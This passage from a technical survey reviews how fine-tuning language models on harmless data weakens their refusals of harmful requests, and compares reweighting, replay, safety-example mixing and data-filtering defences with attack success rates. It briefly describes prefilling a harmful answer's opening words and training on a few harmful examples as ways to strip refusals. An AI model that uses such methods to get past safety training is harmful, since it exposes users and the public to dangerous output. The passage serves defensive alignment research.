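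On this reading, the two experiments are consistent. Gentle training leaves a model near the edge of its safety basin, where the choice of examples can determine whether it refuses a request. That would explain why moderate-gradient examples kept ASR near 5% in the 3,000-example experiment. Harsh training pushes the model well past the edge with almost any data. Selection still reduces the damage, as in the 100-example experiment, where the direction ranking lowered ASR by 9 to 29 points. But an ASR above 50% is unacceptable for a customer-service model, whichever examples the company chose.

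These experiments did not test training on moderate-gradient examples under the harsher settings, so it is unclear how far the norm filter's protection extends. It is also unclear why the two models differed so much under LoRA. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, LLaMA's ASR was 44.8% and Qwen's was 9.1%, although they had started at nearly the same level and full fine-tuning had broken safety in both. Neither elasticity nor the curvature account predicts which model will be more fragile. A wider safety basin in Qwen could explain the result, but the VISAGE scores from Bach and colleagues can't confirm this because they are not comparable between models.

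## Giving less weight to surprising examples and words

If the software company discards hard examples, the model misses what it would have learned from them, such as the names of the company's products. The company could instead keep all 15,000 answers and reduce the influence of the ones that surprise the model most. Several recent methods do this, some for whole examples and some for single tokens. Experiments on these methods measured abilities such as math and coding but not refusals, so any benefit for safety is an inference.

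### Weights that favor easy examples

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, propose a method called FLOW. It computes each example's loss $L_i$ once, under the starting model, and keeps the resulting weights fixed throughout training. The weights should favor easy examples without concentrating on a few of them. FLOW therefore uses the weights $w_i$, adding up to one, that minimize

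$$\sum_i w_i L_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

The first sum alone would put all the weight on the easiest example. The second is smallest when the weights are equal, and $\tau$ sets its importance. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

$$L_i + \tau(\log w_i + 1) + \lambda = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j/\tau}}$$

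Robust-optimization weights have the same form without the minus sign, so they favor hard examples.

Sanyal and colleagues set $\tau$ to the median loss. The table applies this rule to three examples, whose losses and gradient norms are the averages for the low, moderate and high groups in Bach and colleagues' Dolly audit.

| | Loss 1.67, norm 1.35 | Loss 2.33, norm 3.89 | Loss 5.23, norm 16.77 |
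| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOW weight | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Robust weight, same $\tau$ | 14% | 19% | 66% |
| Share of total gradient length, equal weights | 6% | 18% | 76% |
| Share of total gradient length, FLOW | 17% | 37% | 46% |

FLOW cuts the hard example's influence a great deal, but that example still pulls harder than either of the others.

In the main language experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on 395,000 math examples. They compared FLOW with ordinary training and with training that penalized moving the parameters away from their starting values.

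| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Parameter penalty | FLOW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 24.5% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Common sense | 57.2% | 55.1% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 49.6% | 45.6% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Python programming | 28.4% | 16.8% | 24.8% | 26.8% |

FLOW scored 0.8 points lower than ordinary training in math but retained an average of 5.4 points more on the other three tests, mostly in programming. Some of that retention may come from a smaller step size. Sanyal and colleagues chose each method's step size by its math score, and both FLOW and the parameter penalty ended up with half the step size of ordinary training. Adding FLOW to LoRA improved all four scores, which is better evidence that the weights themselves help.

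FLOW reduced accuracy on new tasks more in image classifiers. ResNet-18 was fine-tuned separately on six new image sets, starting from the original network each time. Its average accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, fell from 69.8% to 19.6% with ordinary training and to 65.2% with FLOW. Average accuracy on the new sets was 89.1% with ordinary training and 83.9% with FLOW. On car models, accuracy was 87.9% with ordinary training and 67.2% with FLOW, but on dog breeds FLOW raised it from 80.5% to 86.2%. ImageNet already contains many dog breeds, so FLOW seems to reduce accuracy most where the new task differs most from what the network has already learned.

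### FLOW in a linear model

Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a model that predicts a number as the inner product of its parameters and the input. Let $e$ be the difference between the starting parameters and the ones that solve the new task. The starting model's error on an input $x$ is then $\langle e, x\rangle$, and its loss is the squared error. Only inputs with a large component along $e$ have a high loss. Training on these inputs is also what moves the parameters along $e$, and FLOW gives them little weight.

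The simplest case, with independent, normally distributed inputs, shows how much this slows learning. Let $z$ be the input's component along $e$, measured in standard deviations, and let $a = \tau/\|e\|^2$. The speeds of learning along $e$ and at right angles to it are proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^2 e^{-z^2/a}\big] = \Big(\frac{a}{a+2}\Big)^{3/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-z^2/a}\big] = \Big(\frac{a}{a+2}\Big)^{1/2}$$

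Their ratio is $a/(a+2)$. The median of $z^2$ is about 0.455, so the median rule gives $a = 0.455$ and a ratio of 0.19. The model therefore moves toward the new solution about a fifth as fast as it learns in other directions. If training stops partway, the parameters lie between the old solution and the new one. When both tasks are equally sensitive to the parameters, their combined error at the midpoint is half that at either solution.

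In this model, FLOW ends at the same parameters as ordinary training, because one set of parameters fits all the new data. When inputs are independent, ordinary training with small steps also passes through the same parameters along the way. The published comparison uses one large, fixed step size for ordinary training, so it doesn't show that FLOW does better than stopping ordinary training early. When inputs are correlated, the two methods pass through different parameters, and the proof shows that well-tuned FLOW then does at least as well as averaging the old and new parameters.

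### Two kinds of improbable token

An example's average loss hides large differences between its tokens, and even two tokens with the same loss can affect the model differently. Suppose the model gives two target tokens a probability of 0.01 each, for a loss of 4.6. In the first case, a single rival token has the remaining 0.99. In the second, 99 rivals have 0.01 each. The gradient at the scores has length

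$$\sqrt{(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k^2}$$

which is 1.40 in the first case and about 1.0 in the second.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the first case a confident conflict and attribute most forgetting in supervised fine-tuning to such tokens. They argue that confident conflicts produce very large gradients, but a 40% difference in gradient length seems too small to explain much. The gradient's individual entries differ far more. In the first case, a step lowers the score of one strongly preferred token by as much as it raises the target's, while in the second it lowers each of 99 scores by about a hundredth as much. Overwriting one firm preference could plausibly do more damage to what the model has learned.

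The two cases differ in entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is 0.056 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) computes the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, divides it by its maximum, $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, and uses the result to weight the token's loss. The weight is about 0.02 for the confident conflict and 1 for the uncertain token. Tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly also get low weights, but their gradients were already close to zero.

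Two other methods use only the probability $q$ that the model gives the target token. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights each token's loss by $q$. DFT is motivated by the fact that ordinary fine-tuning has the same average gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/q$ for the target answer, so the reward is very large when the model considers the target unlikely. Multiplying the loss by $q$ makes every reward equal to 1.

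Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, start from the fact that a question can have many good answers. If a quarter of the good answers to a question begin with "Paris", the model should give that token a probability of 25%, and pushing it toward 100% overfits to one example. Let $p^*$ be the right probability, and suppose an update multiplies the token's odds by $e^u$. The divergence between the good answers and the model then changes by

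$$\log(q e^u + 1 - q) - p^* u$$

The derivative with respect to $u$ is the token's new probability minus $p^*$, so the best update moves the probability exactly to $p^*$. This requires

$$u = \log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Since $p^*$ is unknown, InfoSFT uses 0.93 for every token, a value close to the model's average confidence in its own correct answers. The training weight is $q$ times $u$, or zero if $u$ is negative. The table compares the weights, assuming for EAFT that one other token has all the remaining probability.

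| Probability of the target | Ordinary training | DFT | InfoSFT | EAFT, one rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The sizes are comparable only within a column, because a different step size would rescale a whole column. InfoSFT gives the most weight to tokens with a probability slightly above one half. Neither InfoSFT nor DFT distinguishes between one likely alternative token and 99 unlikely ones.

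### Evidence that confident conflicts cause forgetting

In a pilot test, Diao and colleagues ignored the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks, which they take as confirmation that conflicts are the main cause. But they did not run a comparison that ignored an equal number of improbable, high-entropy tokens, so the pilot can't show that confidence matters in addition to low probability.

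The comparison with FLOW and DFT is more useful because those methods do not use entropy. Diao and colleagues trained three chat models on 19,000 math answers written by a larger model. The general score averages tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, math | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen2.5-32B, math | Qwen2.5-32B, general | GLM4-9B, math | GLM4-9B, general |
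| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| FLOW | 69.2 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 40.4 | 71.4 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

EAFT kept the highest general score on all three models. The result for Qwen2.5-32B is the most informative, because that model learned a lot of math. EAFT avoided about two thirds of the general loss and gave up one point in math. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary training added only 1.1 points in math, so EAFT had little learning to preserve, and most of the general loss came from the pronoun test alone. On GLM4-9B, EAFT still lost 3.9 general points, which suggests that conflicts are only part of the cause.

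### When the surprising token is the new knowledge

All these methods risk suppressing what the company wants to teach. When Sanyal and colleagues applied FLOW to single tokens, Gemma's math score ended at 23.7%, slightly below its score before training, compared with 62.6% when they applied it to whole examples. Most token weights were close to 0 or 1, and they suspect that the tokens with weights near 0 were essential for the new task. Weighting whole examples avoids this because a solution's many predictable tokens keep its average loss moderate, so its surprising tokens keep a usable weight.

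Diao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Qwen3-4B's math score fell to 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT and 68.3 before training. They conclude that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. EAFT can also weaken learning of the target task. In training on software tools, it raised the target score by 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for ordinary training. Diao and colleagues advise against EAFT when training is meant to override what the model has already learned, for example to correct an outdated fact.

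In the clearest case, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a new format, in which solutions open with a special marker and a long reasoning trace. The starting model almost never produced the marker, so DFT and InfoSFT gave it almost no weight, and the model learned the format from neither. On AMC competition problems, the model scored 43.7% before training, 52.4% after two passes of ordinary training, 47.5% after InfoSFT and 38.1% after DFT. When one pass of ordinary training came first, it made the marker probable enough that InfoSFT gave it more weight. That combination scored 50.9% on AMC and had the best results on the harder AIME problems.

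How well DFT works also depends on how much the model already knows. On a set of 500 math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 52.8% to 65.4% with DFT, compared with 53.4% after ordinary training. Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 3.2%, reached 15.5% with DFT, compared with 24.0% after ordinary training. InfoSFT scored higher than both methods on each model (69.7% and 27.8%). It also gave a better balance between learning and forgetting on science questions and tool use, although models learned tool use more aggressively with ordinary training. The tests of forgetting covered programming, instruction following and math.

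Li, He and colleagues (2026) criticize these methods most directly in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. A low probability can mean that the model is uncertain and the target contains useful information, or that the model confidently prefers a coherent alternative and the target is noise. Strong correction helps in the first case but may overwrite useful knowledge in the second. EAFT tries to separate the two cases, but it helped little in their experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7 on five math tests with EAFT, 21.9 with ordinary LoRA training and 37.5 with DFT.

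This reverses the ranking that Diao and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies started from different models. Li and colleagues used pretrained models, including a group specialized in math. General scores rose after training, so there was no forgetting to prevent on those tests. Diao and colleagues used chat models and answers from a stronger model.

Li and colleagues also note that these methods only multiply a token's gradient by a weight of zero or more, so they can weaken an update but never reverse it. In terms of the signed score, a weight can make an example that erodes refusals less harmful, but can't make it strengthen them. Their method, SCALE, freezes the change that ordinary training produced and learns where to reduce, enlarge or reverse it. SCALE had the highest math averages, but Li and colleagues chose its permitted range from 42 options using the test scores,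 so the reported gain is optimistic.

For the software company, product names and terse answers are different problems. If a feature is new to the model, its probabilities for the name are spread out, and EAFT would let it learn the name. If the model assigns high probability to an old name, EAFT would hinder the correction. A similar conflict arises when the reply should be only "Paris" but the model assigns high probability to starting with "The". Any of the token methods would then slow learning of the terse format.

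### Refusals and the first few words

Suppressing conflicts at the start of an answer could matter for safety because refusals depend heavily on their opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For a pretrained Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even without alignment, a model learns from its training text that instructions for a crime rarely follow an apology.

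Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the aligned models' attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. The predictions of the aligned and pretrained models differed mostly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer and were much closer after that. Standard alignment does little to change later tokens, for two reasons. People rarely write training answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later harmful text that training would penalize.

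Fine-tuning can therefore undo refusals by changing a few early predictions. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first tokens changed most.

Short answers concentrate training on the first few tokens. If an example's loss is the average over its $T$ tokens, each token's gradient has weight $1/T$. The first five tokens make up 43% of an average-length answer in the high-gradient Dolly group, compared with 2.5% in the low-gradient group. The difference in token weight between short and long answers disappears if the training code averages over all tokens in a batch, because a first token then has the same weight in every answer.

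Harmless answers do not directly train the model to comply with harmful requests. To weaken refusals, a change in how the model starts an answer about France has to carry over to a request for malware, and it is uncertain how far it does. Wang and colleagues' length experiment is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since training on the shortest answers led to the lowest ASR. EAFT might still protect refusals by giving little weight to changes in confident openings, but Diao and colleagues did not test it on harmful requests.

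The dependence on first words is also avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers. The average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 when the training pairs were ordered in stages. The models trained in stages also resisted attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer.

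### Hard questions in the model's own words

On-policy data avoid most confident conflicts because the model being trained writes the answers itself. It rarely samples a token that it gives almost no probability, unless many other tokens are also possible. The questions can still be very hard, as measured by success rate. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and success depends on one step that the model gets right 10% of the time. If the model gives each of the other 199 tokens a probability of 0.97, the average loss of a correct solution is only about 0.04. The one-word answer "Paris" has a high loss even though the question is easy.

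The average update explains the difference more exactly. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, training on fresh samples without selecting among them has no average effect:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

If training keeps only the correct samples, the average update raises $\log s$, where $s$ is the success rate. The model becomes more likely to be right without having to match any particular wording. For the question about France, $s$ is already 1, so the average update is zero.

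*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared forgetting under three training methods in Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game from a larger model's correct answers, from correct answers it had written before training, or through reinforcement learning. In most cases, reinforcement learning reached similar or better scores with much less forgetting, and removing its penalty for departing from the starting model usually made little difference. With supervised training, a smaller step size reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same score on the target task.

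Two of this study's tests of forgetting, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety behavior. But the main results average them with tests of other abilities, so the average alone does not show how much refusals contributed.

Answers that the model wrote before training were not enough to prevent forgetting. As the model changes, these answers stop being typical of what it writes. Generating new ones at the start of each pass over the data reduced forgetting substantially and took less compute than generating them at every step.

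*RL's Razor* (2025) separates the effects of two features of reinforcement learning, training on the model's own answers and using wrong answers as negative examples. Methods that trained on the model's own answers reached the same task performance as methods that used fixed outside answers, but with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, whether or not they used negative examples. That divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. The paper covers forgetting in general, not refusals in particular.

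A toy model built by Chen and colleagues limits this account by showing that supervised training can forget less than reinforcement learning. When the model's predictions form a single bell curve, gaining 0.9 of the overlap with a new target means losing 0.64 of the old overlap under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. The ranking reverses when the model has separate peaks for old and new behavior, because reinforcement learning can then move the new peak and leave the old one in place. Chen and colleagues consider the second case more like a real language model, but it is still an analogy.

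The second result is from Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. After reinforcement learning, the model kept about 68% of the attention heads that had mattered for the task at the start, compared with 52% after supervised training. It also kept more of its earlier abilities (they did not test safety), even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. This weakens the idea that divergence alone determines forgetting. But the comparison is not a clean test of *RL's Razor*, because they measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

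On-policy training also needs a way to score answers, and the model has to succeed sometimes. This training could help the company if the model already solves some customers' problems, but unreliably. If the answer depends on a product code that appears only in the company's records, the model would almost never guess it, and the company would have to supply that surprising token itself.

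## Ways to train on hard examples and keep refusals

The software company wants the lowest task loss that its compute can buy, from a model that still refuses harmful requests. Let $\theta_T$ be the parameters at the end of training, $R$ the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and $C$ the compute spent on scoring examples and on training. The company's problem is then

$$\min\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{ASR}(\theta_T)\le a,\quad R(\theta_T)\le r,\quad C_{\text{score}}+C_{\text{train}}\le B$$

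The company chooses the limits $a$, $r$ and $B$. It needs the limit on $R$ because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

### Four ways to change the drift

ASR has no usable gradient, so the refusal loss has to stand in for it. Suppose that safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, get a share $m$ of each update. The task examples get the rest, with weights $w_i$ that add up to one and target answers $y_i$. After one plain gradient step, the expected change in refusal loss is

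$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\Big[(1-m)\sum_i w_i\,\langle g_{\text{safe}},\, g_i(y_i)\rangle + m\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2\Big]$$

An engineer can change the drift through the step size $\eta$, the weights, the targets or the share $m$. A filter sets some weights to zero. Corrected sampling leaves the effective weights unchanged, so it has no first-order effect on the drift. Rewording a target changes its gradient even if the content stays the same.

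The last term lowers the refusal loss whatever the task examples do. If the average task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ points against the safety gradient, with a negative cosine $\cos\varphi$, the drift stops when

$$m\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\| = (1-m)\,\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,|\cos\varphi|$$

With a task gradient of norm 2, a cosine of −0.05 between the task and safety gradients, and a 5% share of safety examples, the safety examples offset the task gradient's effect on refusals once the safety gradient reaches a norm of 1.9. This norm grows as refusals become less probable, so the safety examples have a stronger effect the further the model has drifted. This may be why small numbers of them work so well.

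Emphasizing hard examples can raise $m$, the share of safety examples that the company needs. If the emphasis makes the average task gradient four times as long at the same angle, $m$ has to rise from 5% to about 17% to stop the drift at the same point. This estimate assumes plain gradient steps and safety examples that represent other harmful requests. If the model memorizes the safety examples, their gradients vanish, and its refusals of other requests can keep weakening.

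### How many safety examples it takes

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. Their pool of 2,483 safety examples included refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. When they added 50 examples of one kind at a time, refusals of harmful requests helped most, so their behavior-aware sampling draws only those, in equal numbers from each category of harm. The table gives the ASR on an attack-strengthened version of SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful requests.

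| Safety examples added | ASR, random choice | ASR, behavior-aware choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The number of safety examples matters more than how they are chosen. Interpolating between the rows, about 130 random examples do as well as 100 chosen ones, and about 200 random ones do as well as 150 chosen ones, so careful selection saves some 30 to 50 examples at these sizes. Pham and colleagues paid roughly 70 cents to have GPT-4o mini turn about 3,000 harmful answers into refusals, so the company would probably gain more from adding another hundred refusals than from choosing the first hundred well. It would need to watch how often the model refuses harmless requests, because that rate rose with the number of safety examples.

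The paper's headline figure is a 41% lower harm score from 0.05% additional data, which would be ten examples, but the result that matches this reduction used 100 examples, or 0.5%.

The main experiment also seems to have used the pretrained Llama 2, not the chat version, so the safety examples may have been teaching refusals as well as preserving them. A model that already refuses reliably might need fewer of them. In a smaller test on Llama 3 Instruct, raising the number of behavior-aware examples from 50 to 100 lowered the harm score from 1.14 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 4.

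### Treating refusals as an earlier task

Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on several tasks in turn without losing the earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues applied six of its methods to refusals. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmless examples, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math word problems, movie-review sentiment or code. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for refusals. The others work as follows:

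- Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety prompts together with the scores $z$ that the aligned model gave each token. During fine-tuning it adds the penalty $\lambda\,\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2$, where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current scores.
- A-GEM stores safety examples too, but uses them only to remove the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, as gradient surgery does.
- Refresh Learning replays safety examples and takes a noisy unlearning step before each batch.
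- Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no safety data. It penalizes changes in the model's last hidden state on the new task's own examples.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each parameter it keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from the new task.

The table gives the ASR after training on harmless data, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the score on each task.

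| Method | ASR, math | ASR, sentiment | ASR, code | Math score | Sentiment score | Code score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
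| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |

The three methods that store safety examples almost eliminated the drift. DER lowered the math score by 2.8 points and A-GEM lowered it by 2.2, from only 24.8, although Alssum and colleagues say that both methods lowered scores by less than two points on every task.

They then made a tenth of the training data harmful. Here they also tested plain mixing, which simply adds safety examples to the dataset.

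| Method | ASR, math | ASR, sentiment | ASR, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| Plain mixing | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Plain mixing provides most of the protection and needs no change to the training code. DER protected best as the share of harmful data grew. With 30% harmful data, its attack success rate on the math task was 4.8%. With 10% harmful data, it needed only 50 stored safety examples for 5,000 training examples to keep the attack success rate at 3.5%.

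LwF needs no stored safety data and causes few needless refusals. After training on the contaminated math data, the LwF model refused 3.0% of harmless requests that only look harmful, compared with 14.4% for DER. But LwF's ASR rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data. All three of its ASR figures, as well as its math and sentiment scores, are the same to the first decimal for clean and contaminated data, so Alssum and colleagues may have entered one set of results twice. That possible error makes LwF a doubtful choice for data that could contain harmful examples.

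None of these experiments emphasized hard examples, but the drift formula suggests that the same methods would work in training that does, if the safety data gets a larger share or weight.

### Rewriting answers in the model's own style

The company could fix a format mismatch by rewording the answer and keeping the question. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) gives the model each question with its reference answer, has it write its own response using the reference as a guide, and then fine-tunes it on those responses. "Paris" might become "The capital of France is Paris", in which every token is probable. If an answer contains a new product code, the code stays improbable after the rewrite, but the words around it add little to the loss.

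This suggests rewriting the company's answers before computing the losses. The highest losses should then come from new content instead of unfamiliar formats, though this is an inference. Rewriting doesn't help where the company wants one-word replies. For those, it could try asking for a one-word answer in the prompt, which should make the short target less surprising to the model.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* provides the most direct safety evidence. It trained Llama 3.2 1B on the model's own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, using five random seeds. The resulting models fulfilled far fewer of 440 unsafe requests than models trained on the original answers. On Dolly, the first pass over its own answers made the model safer, but later passes left it slightly less safe than at the start. The model wrote these answers without seeing the originals,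 so they contained nothing new to it. Answers that a model rewrites from the originals carry some new content and would probably reduce safety more. The paper calls the model instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained version, which would have had fewer refusals to lose.

As a similar test, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, ran a control in which they trained two aligned Llama models for one pass on about 1,200 of the models' own answers to harmless prompts. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 6.8% for the 8B model and from 8.0% to 10.6% for the 3B model. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests, it rose from 11.5% to 12.8% for the 8B model and fell from 20.1% to 11.8% for the 3B model. Training a model on answers in its own style therefore reduces the drift but doesn't guarantee that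 the model will keep refusing.

Doing this repeatedly is riskier. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that safety can degrade when a model keeps training on its own harmless outputs, so the company has little reason to run one round of self-training after another. It does have some reason to regenerate answers during training, because Chen and colleagues found that stale answers lead to more forgetting than fresh ones.

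### Filters that use other signals

Three filters rank harmless training data by signals other than gradient norm. Like SafeTulu, all of them need reference data on safety.

SEAL, from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, learns a weight $\sigma_i$ for each training example. It looks for the weights that lead to the lowest loss on a safe dataset after training:

$$\min_{\sigma}\; L_{\text{safe data}}(\theta^*(\sigma))\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\sigma)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \sigma_i L_i(\theta)$$

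SEAL trains one copy of a model on the safe data and the weighted task data, and a second copy on only the weighted task data. If the first copy has a higher loss on a task example than the second, learning the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight.

The main experiments used a version that takes less compute because it drops the second copy and treats that copy's loss as zero. This version lowers an example's weight in proportion to its loss under the first copy, so it penalizes hard examples in general, including ones that conflict with nothing and are hard only because they contain a new product name.

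SEAL worked well when about a fifth of the data came from a set of potentially unsafe conversations. GPT-4 rated the SEAL model's answers to harmful requests better than those of an ordinarily trained Llama 3 8B 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on a random selection of the data. In the experiment that resembles the company's case, which used harmless data and Llama 2 7B Chat, the rates were 52.6% for SEAL and 53.5% for random selection.

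LARF, from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looks at a model's internal state. It first makes the weights of one layer at a time 10% or 20% larger or smaller, and counts how the number of refusals changes on prompts that the model tends to refuse needlessly. In both Llama models tested, the 13th layer had the strongest effect. LARF then takes the state $r_i$ of that layer at the end of each training example and compares it with the average states for harmful answers and for refusals:

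$$s_i = \cos(r_i,\, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_i,\, r_{\text{safe}})$$

DataShield, from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, starts from 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The average state for the harmful answers minus the average for the refusals gives a compliance direction $v$. The filter picks the layer in which the two kinds of answer separate best, and scores an example by how far its target lies beyond the model's own answer in that direction:

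$$s_i = \langle h(y_i^{\text{target}}) - h(y_i^{\text{own}}),\, v\rangle$$

Generating an answer to every prompt would take a lot of compute, so DataShield uses the model's state at the end of the prompt instead of its answer.

| Filter | Reference data | Published scoring cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEAL | A large safe dataset (about 50,000 to 112,000 examples) | 6 hours on 8 GPUs, or 40 hours on 2 |
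| LARF | Harmful prompts with both kinds of answer, and prompts refused needlessly | 10 to 30 minutes on 1 GPU |
| DataShield | 100 harmful prompts with both kinds of answer | 30 minutes on 1 GPU |

The compute figures come from the LARF and DataShield papers, which used different GPUs. For each method, Zhang and colleagues also removed the 2,000 examples it rated riskiest out of 10,000 and trained on the rest with LoRA. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of requests that fine-tuned models answer unusually often.

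| Model and data | Before training | No filter | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 43.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

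(The table leaves out Qwen2.5 on Dolly, because its published figures without a filter match another method's figures for Llama 3 in all three safety tests, which is probably a copying error.)

DataShield did best in every row, but on Dolly the models still answered about half or more of the requests. The comparison also lacks a model trained after removing 2,000 examples at random, which matters because the amount of data alone had a large effect. Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 21.5% after training on 1,000 random Dolly examples and 80.5% after 10,000.

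Li and colleagues (2025) did compare LARF with random removal, on code, medical and math data. LARF lowered the attack success rate by an average of only 2.7 points more than random removal did, mostly on code, with task scores almost unchanged. They acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety. A gap this small needs to be checked with repeated runs, because results can vary by more than that between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed and the randomness of its answers.

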